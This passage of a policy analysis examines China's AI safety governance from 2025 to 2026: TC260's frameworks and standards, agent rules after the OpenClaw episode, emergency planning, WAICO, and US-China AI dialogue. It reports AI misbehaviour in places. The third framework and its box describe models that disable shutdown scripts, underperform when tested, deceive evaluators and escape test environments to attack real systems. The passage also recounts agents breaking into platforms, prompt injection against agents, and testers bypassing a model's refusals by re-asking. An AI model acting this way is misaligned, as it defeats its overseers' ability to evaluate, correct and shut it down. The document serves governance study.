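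An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the companies Alibaba and Huawei also contributed to the second version, along with leading laboratories and universities. According to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* in OhmyNews, 26 organisations worked on the third.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A danger that future AI might pose | The same danger, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing it becomes a principle | Also a fault that existing models have already shown |
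| Dangerous misuse | Access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | The spread of such knowledge | A new section on cyberattacks, including attacks that agents begin on their own |
| Risk grading | No grading principles | Grading principles | Five levels |
| Who should do what | General advice to developers, providers and users | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage from research to use | Guidelines for the same stages, and distinct roles for government, companies and industry bodies |

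The language on loss of control changed the most. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. AI Safety in China already considered this a substantial treatment of frontier risks. The 2025 drafters added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert later explained on CAC's website that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

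TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this danger as already present. Its list of model risks includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of their isolated environment and attacked real outside systems to improve their scores.

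The box names no model, but its readers would probably have thought of recent cases. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got past the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This affects every testing programme in China, because a model that hides its abilities can receive a green rating it does not deserve.

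TC260 goes further in the preface, warning that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed human control. It also wants work on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks. But in the same passage it makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", so the warning is not a call to slow down.

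The 2026 drafters worry that people with little skill can now tell an AI in plain language to carry out a complex cyberattack, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. They also acknowledge that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-source models, in which Chinese companies lead, and that a developer cannot repair every copy once a model is public. They add that outsiders have difficulty checking the safeguards on closed models, which only the developer can see.

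Even so, the framework is not mainly about frontier AI. It lists foreign export controls among the "inherent" risks, close to flaws in chips and software. OhmyNews points out that the list also includes cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security, and that an appendix includes respect for national sovereignty among the principles of trustworthy AI. The term *anquan* still covers all of these.

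### Grades, tasks and the force of guidance

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the grading principles as one of the two main changes of 2025. Under the 2026 version, an evaluator is to grade a system by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, then match the precautions to the grade. Because two of these three criteria depend on deployment, the grade could miss dangers that a model poses before anyone deploys it. The Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines are better suited to such a model because they start from what it could do in a particular scenario.

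The division of tasks has also become more detailed. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the second version as a move from a static list of risks to managing a system throughout its life. For instance, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy models should check outside tools for vulnerabilities.

Officials and experts explained the third version's division of labour in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Government departments improve the rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and evaluation. Companies have the main responsibility and must consider safety at every step from design to retirement. Industry bodies collect examples of good practice, share news of incidents and draft group standards, some of which may later become national standards.

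Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described three layers of assessment, in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review and spot-check. This is the closest the framework's official presentation comes to a plan for combining technical skill with authority. Li did not name the regulator or the third parties, and the ministries would have to agree on both.

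Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, admitted in the same report that China lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models, and he called for this gap to be filled urgently. His remark carries weight because he works for the regulator's own technical service. The faults he listed are much more ordinary than loss of control.

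No version of the framework is law. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said on state television that the third version gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies, according to CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies therefore have a reason to meet it first, and customers may trust them more if they do. The wording is more cautious in the English excerpts of the interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), which say only that regulators "may follow" the guideline.

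A non-binding standard like this works when the regulator controls something the company needs. Companies had reason to follow TC260's tests of chatbot answers because they needed a filing number from CAC, but they do not need a comparable number for dangerous capabilities. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI while it holds back from new binding rules. If that is right, CAC has chosen to leave the standard without legal force and could build on it to write binding rules later.

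### How a standard becomes binding

TC260 can publish several kinds of document, of which a framework is the loosest. In January 2025 it issued the AI Safety Standards System, a plan listing the standards it meant to write to carry out the first framework. The most modest of its other documents is the practice guide, which its secretariat can issue on its own. A TC260 draft guide from January 2026 on the safe use of AI describes such guides as technical documents that give practical advice on laws, standards and topical events.

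An unusually wide range of bodies helped draft that guide. The guide does not bind them, which makes it easier to involve so many. The participants included information or research centres under the authorities for broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management, as well as two state banks, CNCERT and several technology companies.

National standards rank higher, and China's Standardization Law distinguishes two main kinds. A recommended standard, marked GB/T, is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an official procedure relies on it. Nobody may sell a product or provide a service that fails a mandatory standard, marked GB. The law reserves mandatory standards for purposes such as protecting health, life, property and national security.

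For a recommended standard, a committee such as TC260 writes a draft, invites public comment, reviews the text and sends it to the national standards authority for approval. For a mandatory standard, a central government department has to propose the project and take charge of the drafting and review, though it can give a committee much of the work. The State Council, or a body acting with its authority, then approves the standard. A mandatory standard on frontier AI would therefore need a department willing to take responsibility for it.

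TC260's requirements for generative AI began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a recommended national standard in April 2025. IAPS noted that an early draft of the technical document mentioned deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the later standard did not. A text can lose content as it gains status, since companies and ministries have more reason to argue over each line when regulators may enforce it.

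### A working group with a seat for each ministry

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a new working group on AI safety, WG9. According to AI Safety in China, a special group for emerging technologies had previously covered AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. In April 2026, the committee's published plan still matched the 2024 framework.

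Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. CAC can draw on CNCERT, CAICT belongs to MIIT, and the Third Research Institute gives the police a place in the group's leadership. Foreign analysts have long linked Hou's centre to the Ministry of State Security.

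If they are right about the centre, the four authorities with the strongest claims over AI *anquan* each have a vice-chair and none has the chair. Like CnAISDA, this arrangement avoids choosing between them, but the membership is very different. CnAISDA includes two MIIT think tanks and nobody from CAC, the police or state security. The ministries may have cared more about a group whose drafts can become rules than about one that holds meetings with foreigners.

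A more mundane explanation is that TC260 is a cybersecurity committee and these are its usual participants. CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security had helped write the 2024 requirements for generative AI. Even so, the security agencies have named representatives in the drafting of AI safety standards, which they rarely have in the public debate. NDRC, MOST and the Foreign Ministry have nobody among the leaders.

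Giving the chair to a scientist whose laboratory tests models for frontier risks may matter more than the balance among the deputies. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. His position is also awkward, because the Shanghai AI Lab, which he directs, builds models, and he now leads the group that will write standards for its competitors.

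TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were closer to products already on the market:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people, such as AI companions
- the safety of agents
- safeguards around AI systems
- data security and personal information.

Work on agents and safeguards could cover some frontier risks, but none of the six headings is about weapons or tests of dangerous capabilities. Zhou can influence the discussion, but the programme reflects what the committee and the ministries want done soon. Concordia AI, the only non-governmental group among the main testers, has since joined WG9 and can contribute to drafting.

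### The response to OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread through China so fast in early 2026 that the authorities could not wait for a standard. The main risk came from what people allowed it to do. An agent that can read web pages and access a user's data may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page, which is called prompt injection. The table follows the account in *AI Safety in China*.

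| When in 2026 | Body | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
| Mid-March | CNCERT | Warned of prompt injection, misread commands, malicious plugins and known flaws |
| A week later | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation |
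| After the warnings | CNCERT | Wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| After the warnings | TC260 | Drafted a practice guide covering everything from installation to removal |
| After the warnings | AI Industry Alliance | Collected good practice from cloud providers and ran security tests |

Researchers worked alongside the agencies. CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and published a fix, and Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a five-layer security framework. Beijing-AISI's audit tool was part of the same effort. The alliance had already organised safety commitments for agents, which 13 companies signed in early February.

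The warnings reached a wide audience. The state security manual attracted more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. Agent safety also drew comment from outside the security agencies. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration under NDRC, said a good agent should be "an honest risk communicator".

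This sequence shows a rough division of labour. Vulnerability specialists issued the first warning, security agencies explained the danger to the public, the standards committee turned the advice into a procedure, and testers examined the cloud services that many people used to run the agent. Focusing on cloud providers was sensible because a few large companies are easier to influence than many users.

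The agencies also duplicated one another's work, with three issuing warnings and two issuing guidance for deployment. Some of the repetition was useful, because MIIT's database covered faulty versions of the software, CNCERT covered methods of attack, and the Ministry of State Security covered misinformation. But about five weeks passed between the first warning and CNCERT's, and no agency appears to have been in charge. A company that wanted to follow official advice had to combine MIIT's notice, CNCERT's guidance and TC260's draft itself.

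OpenClaw was a fairly easy case because anyone could obtain and inspect the program, and its flaws resembled those that cybersecurity agencies have handled for years. Warnings, guides and tests were a reasonable response, and the account in AI Safety in China mentions no order to withdraw the software. An unreleased model with a dangerous ability would be harder to handle, because only the developer might know about it and a public warning would not contain it.

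### From warnings to rules for agents

Within weeks of the OpenClaw warnings, TC260 published a 90-page report on agent safety. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. Most are everyday dangers such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and one failure setting off others. The measures also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so TC260 was at least partly concerned with loss of control.

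The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. A general security framework for agents comes first, and others cover testing, connections between agents, and the grading of agent applications. Work on some related documents had begun before OpenClaw, including an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. China has also issued GB/Z 185-2026, a standard on agents' identities. The GB/Z prefix means that it is technical guidance.

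On 8 May 2026 CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on the use and development of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of governance rather than as another application of large language models. The three departments want developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. They also say users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

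"Operational loss of control" is a narrower idea than the loss of control that worries Yao or Zeng. It covers an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its operators. This is useful to a regulator because the same controls help in both cases and a company can test them today. But a company could meet the requirement with an ordinary stop button without finding out whether its model would try to get around the button.

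Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, written by lawyers, calls the May text a policy document but says it indicates where regulators are heading. The text contains principles, minimum safety demands and a scheme for sorting agents by type and risk. The sequel, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, suggests that clients divide their agents into four levels, which shows how such a policy can affect companies before anyone enforces it. An agent that only reads and summarises documents would be at the lowest level, and one that makes payments, gives medical advice or changes production systems would be at the highest. Agents in the top two levels would face stricter approval, testing before launch and continuous monitoring.

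China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first such standard in the world. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, the same behaviour that the third framework described two weeks later. CAC therefore has a stated reason to want the standard to cover more than faulty plugins.

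A mandatory standard would be the largest step yet towards a binding safety requirement for advanced AI that is not about content. Its reach would depend on details the drafters have not yet settled in public. A standard for finished agents might not cover the underlying model, and a standard for products on sale would not cover models that developers use only internally. Someone would also have to check compliance. The Straits Times reports that under existing Chinese standards, developers can commission outside assessments, and evaluation bodies and independent researchers are expected to help test open models. If companies can choose their own assessors, the results will depend heavily on how strict those assessors are.

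### Planning for an AI emergency

China has a system for responding to AI accidents that is separate from the standards meant to prevent them. The State Council added AI to its overall national emergency plan in an early 2025 revision. The third framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats almost word for word the Politburo's April 2025 call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring and safety oversight, but AI Safety in China found that the article created no new duties for developers.

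TC260 issued the most detailed instructions on 22 September 2025, in a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. The guide covers three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, including answers that share hacking techniques; damage to data, such as leaks and poisoning; and cyberattacks on the AI service itself. Companies judge how serious an incident is by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society.

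Those judgements lead to one of four levels. At the top are "especially major" incidents, for example large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be one level lower, and the last two levels cover lesser incidents. Four phases of work go with the levels:

- Companies prepare by forming response teams, holding drills and maintaining a library of tests.
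- They monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, with automatic alerts.
- When an incident occurs, they classify it, contain it and report it to regulators. Containing it may mean suspending the service or retraining the model.
- Afterwards they review what happened and update their plans.

AI Safety in China notes that the procedure closely follows China's existing rules for cybersecurity incidents. Companies and officials will find it familiar, and it gives them a reporting channel they could use for worse events. But the guide refers only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and does not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. It also addresses companies that provide a service, so little in it would apply to a developer whose unreleased model escapes a test environment.

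One reason is that TC260 published the guide in the same month as the second framework and before OpenClaw, when chatbots were still the main concern. The Mondaq lawyers still advise companies to use it as the starting point for their agent plans, but warn that agent incidents need different handling from traditional cybersecurity emergencies. An agent may have sent payments or altered a production system by the time anyone notices, and switching it off does not undo that.

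The scales for grading danger are not linked to each other either. TC260 grades risks in five levels and incidents in four, and the Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into three zones. The scales measure different things, so they need not match, but an official would need to know which test result counts as an emergency, and a red rating from the lab does not activate any response plan.

Legal scholars have proposed closing part of this gap by giving the duty to developers. The team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants its next model law to require risk management for foundation models and agents throughout their life cycle, including early warning and emergency response. Developers would have to monitor and assess their systems for failures that could lead to a catastrophe. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law also want the law to include warning mechanisms,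 emergency procedures and liability for extreme risks. A developer's internal safety policy could then provide the warning that starts an emergency response. This would require a measured threshold, a person who must report when it is crossed, and an authority that must respond. WG9 could write the threshold and the reporting duty into a standard, since both are largely technical, but the government would have to name the authority.

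## Who represents China abroad, 2025 to 2026

Other governments also need to know which Chinese body to talk to about dangerous AI. The international network of safety institutes does not include China, and its members have run joint tests without it. In these tests, several institutes give the same tasks to the same model and compare results to see where their methods differ. Chinese testers could read what the members published, but they had no say in choosing the tasks or deciding what counted as a failure. A recognised Chinese counterpart was therefore useful for diplomatic as well as technical reasons, and CnAISDA could fill the diplomatic role even though it did no testing itself.

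Foreign testers have evaluated Chinese models even though China is outside the network. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a study that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 17 July 2026. Both open models in the study were Chinese. In offensive cyber skills, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched those from five months earlier. In 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. DeepSeek's model refused some tasks, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times.

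The British testers could find this weakness without a Chinese partner because anyone can obtain an open model. A partner would be more useful for persuading DeepSeek to fix it. CnAISDA could pass on the warning but could not make the company act.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Xi promoted it himself that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next WAIC opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, none of them a major Western democracy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among the reported members.

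WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to ASPI's summary of a *People's Daily* report, it aims to help developing countries build AI capacity, create an open-source ecosystem and share good practice in AI governance. At WAIC, Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and centres for applying AI, run with bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League.

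Only one of these aims, sharing good practice, leaves room for safety work. Xi's speech presenting WAICO at WAIC did address safety, and one leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that those passages "could have been written by me". But none of the aims commits WAICO to testing models, setting limits on dangerous capabilities or responding to incidents.

WAICO could acquire one later. Several Chinese participants told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But such a standard might be linked to the UN instead, and WAICO's membership is poorly suited to it. ASPI points out that the founding members do not have the most advanced AI industries, which leaves China free to set the agenda. A safety standard agreed among them would cover many countries that use frontier models but few, apart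 from China, that build them.

WAICO also seems at odds with China's stated preference for the UN as the main forum. All UN members had held their first dedicated meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than two weeks before WAIC. Guterres used it to promote a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing, which is close to what WAICO offers. Graylin and colleagues write that China may want to establish its standards before the UN agrees on anything binding, or that the two efforts may complement each other. Graylin thinks China does intend to set standards first, but that WAICO's work will complement the UN's in practice.

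### WAICO has not replaced CnAISDA

When Li proposed WAICO in 2025, AI Frontiers suggested that its broader mandate might sideline CnAISDA. WAICO already outranks CnAISDA politically. The foreign minister signed WAICO's agreement and Xi praised it in his first WAIC keynote, while the most senior known public endorsement of CnAISDA in its first year came from the head of an NDRC research centre.

But WAICO has not taken over CnAISDA's work. CnAISDA was still holding closed meetings on frontier risks at WAIC in July 2026, and Triolo saw it there in workshops and international discussions alongside the Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua. Asia Society also names CnAISDA as one of the bodies that should provide expert advice for talks with Washington. WAICO deals with its member governments, most of them from developing countries, while CnAISDA deals with safety institutes and scientists in countries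 that did not join WAICO. WAICO would need some of those countries as members, or at least as observers, before it could do CnAISDA's job.

The ministries have also become involved. During WAIC 2026, according to ASPI, NDRC published an action plan for developing AI capacity around the world, MIIT published one for an ethical governance framework, and CAC published an initiative on trustworthy AI agents that includes security throughout an agent's life. CAC's initiative matters most for safety because CAC has powers over AI products in China. A foreign official who wants to discuss agent safety with China now has at least three plausible places to start, although one purpose of CnAISDA was to provide a single contact.

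### Talks with the United States

China has changed who runs its most important foreign channel, the one with Washington. In the table, the details for 2024 and May 2026 come from Asia Society, and the later ones come from the press reports discussed below.

| Meeting | Who led for China | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | First talks between the two governments on AI |
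| Lima, November 2024 | Xi | Both presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi | Agreement to start new talks on AI |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Vice Premier He Lifeng | First AI talks under the trade mechanism |
| Washington, late September 2026 | Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi | Call for AI to stay under human control; an understanding on military AI, according to the US |

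Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coldly to the Biden administration's proposal for talks because it resented American export controls. Beijing later decided it had little to lose by talking.

In Geneva, a senior director from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. China sent the foreign ministry's North America diplomats rather than officials from its arms control department. Neither delegation's leaders came from an institution that could test a frontier model or control its release. Asia Society considers this the main reason the channel did not survive the change of US administration.

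Gewirtz's account suggests a simpler reason, which is that the US did not want the talks because Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials in the new administration openly mocked AI safety. Better technical staff might have made the Geneva channel more useful, but they could hardly have kept it open against the US government's wishes.

American interest revived in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. Gewirtz says it made officials see dangerous capabilities as real rather than hypothetical. In the same discussion, held as the Beijing summit began, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said he thought the US was pushing for the subject more than China was. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two presidents agreed at the summit to begin a new round of AI safety talks. Beijing announced this as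 a formal outcome, but Washington at first published no matching statement.

### One dialogue, two names

He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Bessent called the new forum the "US-China AI dialogue".

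By the end of that week the American name had changed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements after Xi's state visit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due no later than November, and both announced a channel for incidents.

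The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese statement does not use it. The disagreement reflects Trump's dislike of the phrase "artificial intelligence" and does not suggest that the two governments plan to discuss different technologies.

The two sides may well have different ideas of an "incident", though. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the word covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the line. Bessent had national security incidents in mind. A Chinese official who followed TC260's emergency guide for generative AI might report a rumour campaign but not a model that escaped from a laboratory. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has described the case in which a channel would matter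 most. If AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would need a quick way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

### The November meeting

Earlier in November, Bessent raised expectations for the next exchange by saying that the US and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also promised a direct alert channel for serious incidents. The two countries' joint trade board met by video on 13 November, but ABC Color's *China y EEUU abordan por videoconferencia rebajas arancelarias mutuas* (2026) mentions only tariffs, farm trade and other matters of common interest.

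Xi and Trump met on 19 November at that year's APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to Beijing's account of the meeting, Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence". Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this account contained no binding agreement on AI.

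Bessent described the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not say what counts as a major operation or how either country could check that the other was complying. Leaders can also agree on such a principle without help from people who test models.

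Trump's position was less clear. At the APEC meeting he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session in November on testing methods, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

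### Trade officials at the table

He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China, and the officials around him deal with trade. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, spoke for China after the New York talks. The Ministry of Commerce then announced that follow-up work would stay under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China had therefore moved responsibility for AI talks from the Foreign Ministry, which ran the Geneva talks, to its economic officials. The US similarly gave responsibility to the Treasury, which has a small staff for the task and has traditionally had little to do with AI.

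It makes sense for trade officials to run the dialogue because they meet often, and He Lifeng and Bessent can take a problem directly to their presidents. He Lifeng also has influence inside NDRC through former colleagues, according to Asia Society. But the Ministry of Commerce cannot direct CAC, MIIT or the security ministries, and a trade dispute may disrupt the dialogue. Greer said export controls were not part of the AI discussion in New York. Yet the US tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

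No Chinese technical body is known to have attended any of the 2026 talks. Press accounts of the New York round name ministers and trade negotiators. Asia Society had suggested watching whether the Chinese team included Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, as a sign of how seriously Beijing would treat the technical side. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be an awkward choice to represent China because it has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025. The Shanghai AI Lab has the most relevant test results, but it builds models that compete with American ones.

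### Whether diplomacy will push China to choose a tester

Asia Society argues that talks of this kind cannot make much progress without a counterpart that has both skill and authority. Each side needs people who can define a dangerous threshold and measure a model against it in order to discuss testing, and somebody who can make its own companies comply in order to keep an agreement. Without both, it says, support from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process".

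American negotiators who wanted a technical partner would have to ask Beijing to name one, because CnAISDA cannot fill that role. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could therefore force China to concentrate its testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give those members more power. Asia Society would welcome this.

CnAISDA was created partly because of demand from abroad, which supports part of the argument. But China met that demand without reorganising its institutions, and it could do so again by sending a delegation with one expert from each of the main testers. Trade officials and presidents have also handled the dialogue so far, so nobody has yet had to choose an institution to represent China.

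The pressure would grow if the two sides began to compare tests. Asia Society expects chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to be among the easier subjects, because neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties, while cyber tests touch on both countries' own operations. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024. Chinese testers do not appear to have comparable links with the security services, and the Shanghai AI Lab has not updated its biological and chemical tests since 2025. China would therefore have little to contribute on one of the easier subjects, which might persuade Beijing to invest in a stronger tester or to avoid the subject.

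Chinese officials may also prefer to keep their best testers away from the talks. Former US officials told Chow that the talks were worth having partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and China's security ministries can see that too. Sheehan favours working-level exchanges about testing because Chinese developers test far less for frontier risks than American ones do, but he acknowledges that learning how to test for a capability can help somebody build it. People in Washington, in turn, may suspect that Chinese researchers are asking for American technology when they say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model.

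The US does not offer much of an example either. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the government's testing centre after four days. China has little reason to reorganise its institutions to match a counterpart whose position is so uncertain.

Triolo's doubt is more fundamental, because he argues in his part of Graylin and colleagues' report that Beijing deliberately spreads AI safety over several institutions, as it does with semiconductors and quantum technology. He sees a useful division of labour emerging, in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. He wants China to combine these strengths in a trusted national capability, but he does not expect a single agency like the British or American ones. The division may be less clear than he suggests, since Beijing-AISI has built its own benchmark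 and the Shanghai AI Lab has written its own risk thresholds. But if China's leaders see the system as he does, they are unlikely to change it for the convenience of foreigners.

Cooperation might not require one Chinese body to act as the counterpart. Graylin heard a proposal at WAIC for the two countries to keep their separate rules and agree only on how these connect, through common names for types of incident, a standard reporting form, shared sets of tests and recognition of each other's results. It followed the example of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which the two adversaries made without trusting each other. Several Chinese bodies could use the same tests and forms without merging.

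The incident channel would put more pressure on Beijing to choose a single representative than an exchange of testing methods, which five institutes could attend together. One office would have to answer an urgent message from Washington and find out quickly what happened. A response as uncoordinated as the one to OpenClaw would not be good enough in a crisis between two governments. The office would not need to test models itself. CNCERT, which already handles cyber emergencies, could answer the message and ask a laboratory for advice. China could therefore have a clear emergency contact without unifying its testing institutes.

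## Who should have authority over frontier models, the argument in 2026

Even with an emergency contact for Washington, Beijing would still have to decide who can order a Chinese developer to hold back a dangerous model. During 2026, Chinese officials, scientists and lawyers talked more openly about how to divide responsibility for AI safety. They mostly discussed research, standards and the duties of companies, and few addressed who should be able to give such an order.

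### Signs that the question has shifted

On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed evening workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the US and India. One subject of the open discussion was the "positioning and role of AI safety research institutions", according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Two years earlier, Chinese experts were asking whether China would have such an institution.

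The subject was one of three. The others were evaluation methods and mutual recognition of standards. The published account does not record anyone's opinion on the subject, which also concerned only research institutions. CnAISDA's members have obvious reasons to discuss who should do which research, but they could not give one another the power to stop a release.

The speeches suggest that members were still taking on new work more than dividing it among themselves. Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models, although five other Chinese organisations were already testing models or preparing to. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Lab presented a maturity model, a scale for rating safety capability. TC260 had made a similar scale one of its priorities for the year, and the lab's director chairs the committee's working group on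 AI safety, WG9, so this research could become a standard fairly quickly.

Xi Jinping had opened WAIC the day before with a speech that assumed AI needs governance. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told Lin and Chen in *From digital to embodied intelligence* that Xi asked how people should get along with thinking machines and "how to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making". Gong summarised Xi's four recommendations as openness, awareness of risk, respect for different civilisations and international solidarity, none of which defines the role of any Chinese ministry.

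Another passage could even make a strong regulator harder to justify. Xi urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", according to The Indian Express's *In China's creation of new global AI body*. He was presumably thinking of the US government, which had ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. But a Chinese agency that wanted to block models on security grounds would have to explain why it was not doing the same.

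The conference's 15-point statement comes closer to a list of duties. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under control, and for clear limits on what agents may decide, according to HK01's *世界AI大會提15項共識* (2026). It also calls on leading companies to develop frontier models cautiously and fit them with guardrails. The published points do not specify which authority should check that companies do this.

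The World Internet Conference's report on frontier AI, published in November, called for stable divisions of responsibility. It also compared public information on 24 countries, using six dimensions and 22 indicators, and found most of them stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation. Governments have apparently found it easier to create institutions than to equip them to carry out evaluations or enforce the results.

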